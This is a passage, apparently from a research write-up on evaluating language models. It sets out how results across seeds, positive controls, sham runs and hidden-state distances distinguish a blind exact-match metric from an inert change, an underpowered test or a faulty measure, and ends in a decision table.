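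If results had varied across seeds as much as they did in the Greek experiment, the interval would have been too wide to support any claim about the metric. If the reworded questions, the probes and further fine-tuning had all given equivalent results, the best conclusion would have been that the change had no effect within the range tested. If the large distance had disappeared after centring the hidden states, the measure of internal change would most likely have been at fault.

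| Internal change | Exact match | Positive control | Other tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than seed variation | Equivalent | Detected | Relevant effect, absent in sham runs | Blind metric |
| Larger than seed variation | Equivalent | Detected | Equivalent | Inert change, within the range tested |
| Larger than seed variation | Interval extends beyond the margin | Missed or not run | Unclear | Underpowered test |
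| Large on one measure but not on others | Equivalent | Detected | Equivalent | Faulty measure of internal change |
| Larger than seed variation | Equivalent | Missed, despite enough questions and runs | Any result | Floor, ceiling or scoring fault |
| Larger than seed variation | Equivalent | Detected | Same effect in sham runs | Side effect of the procedure |
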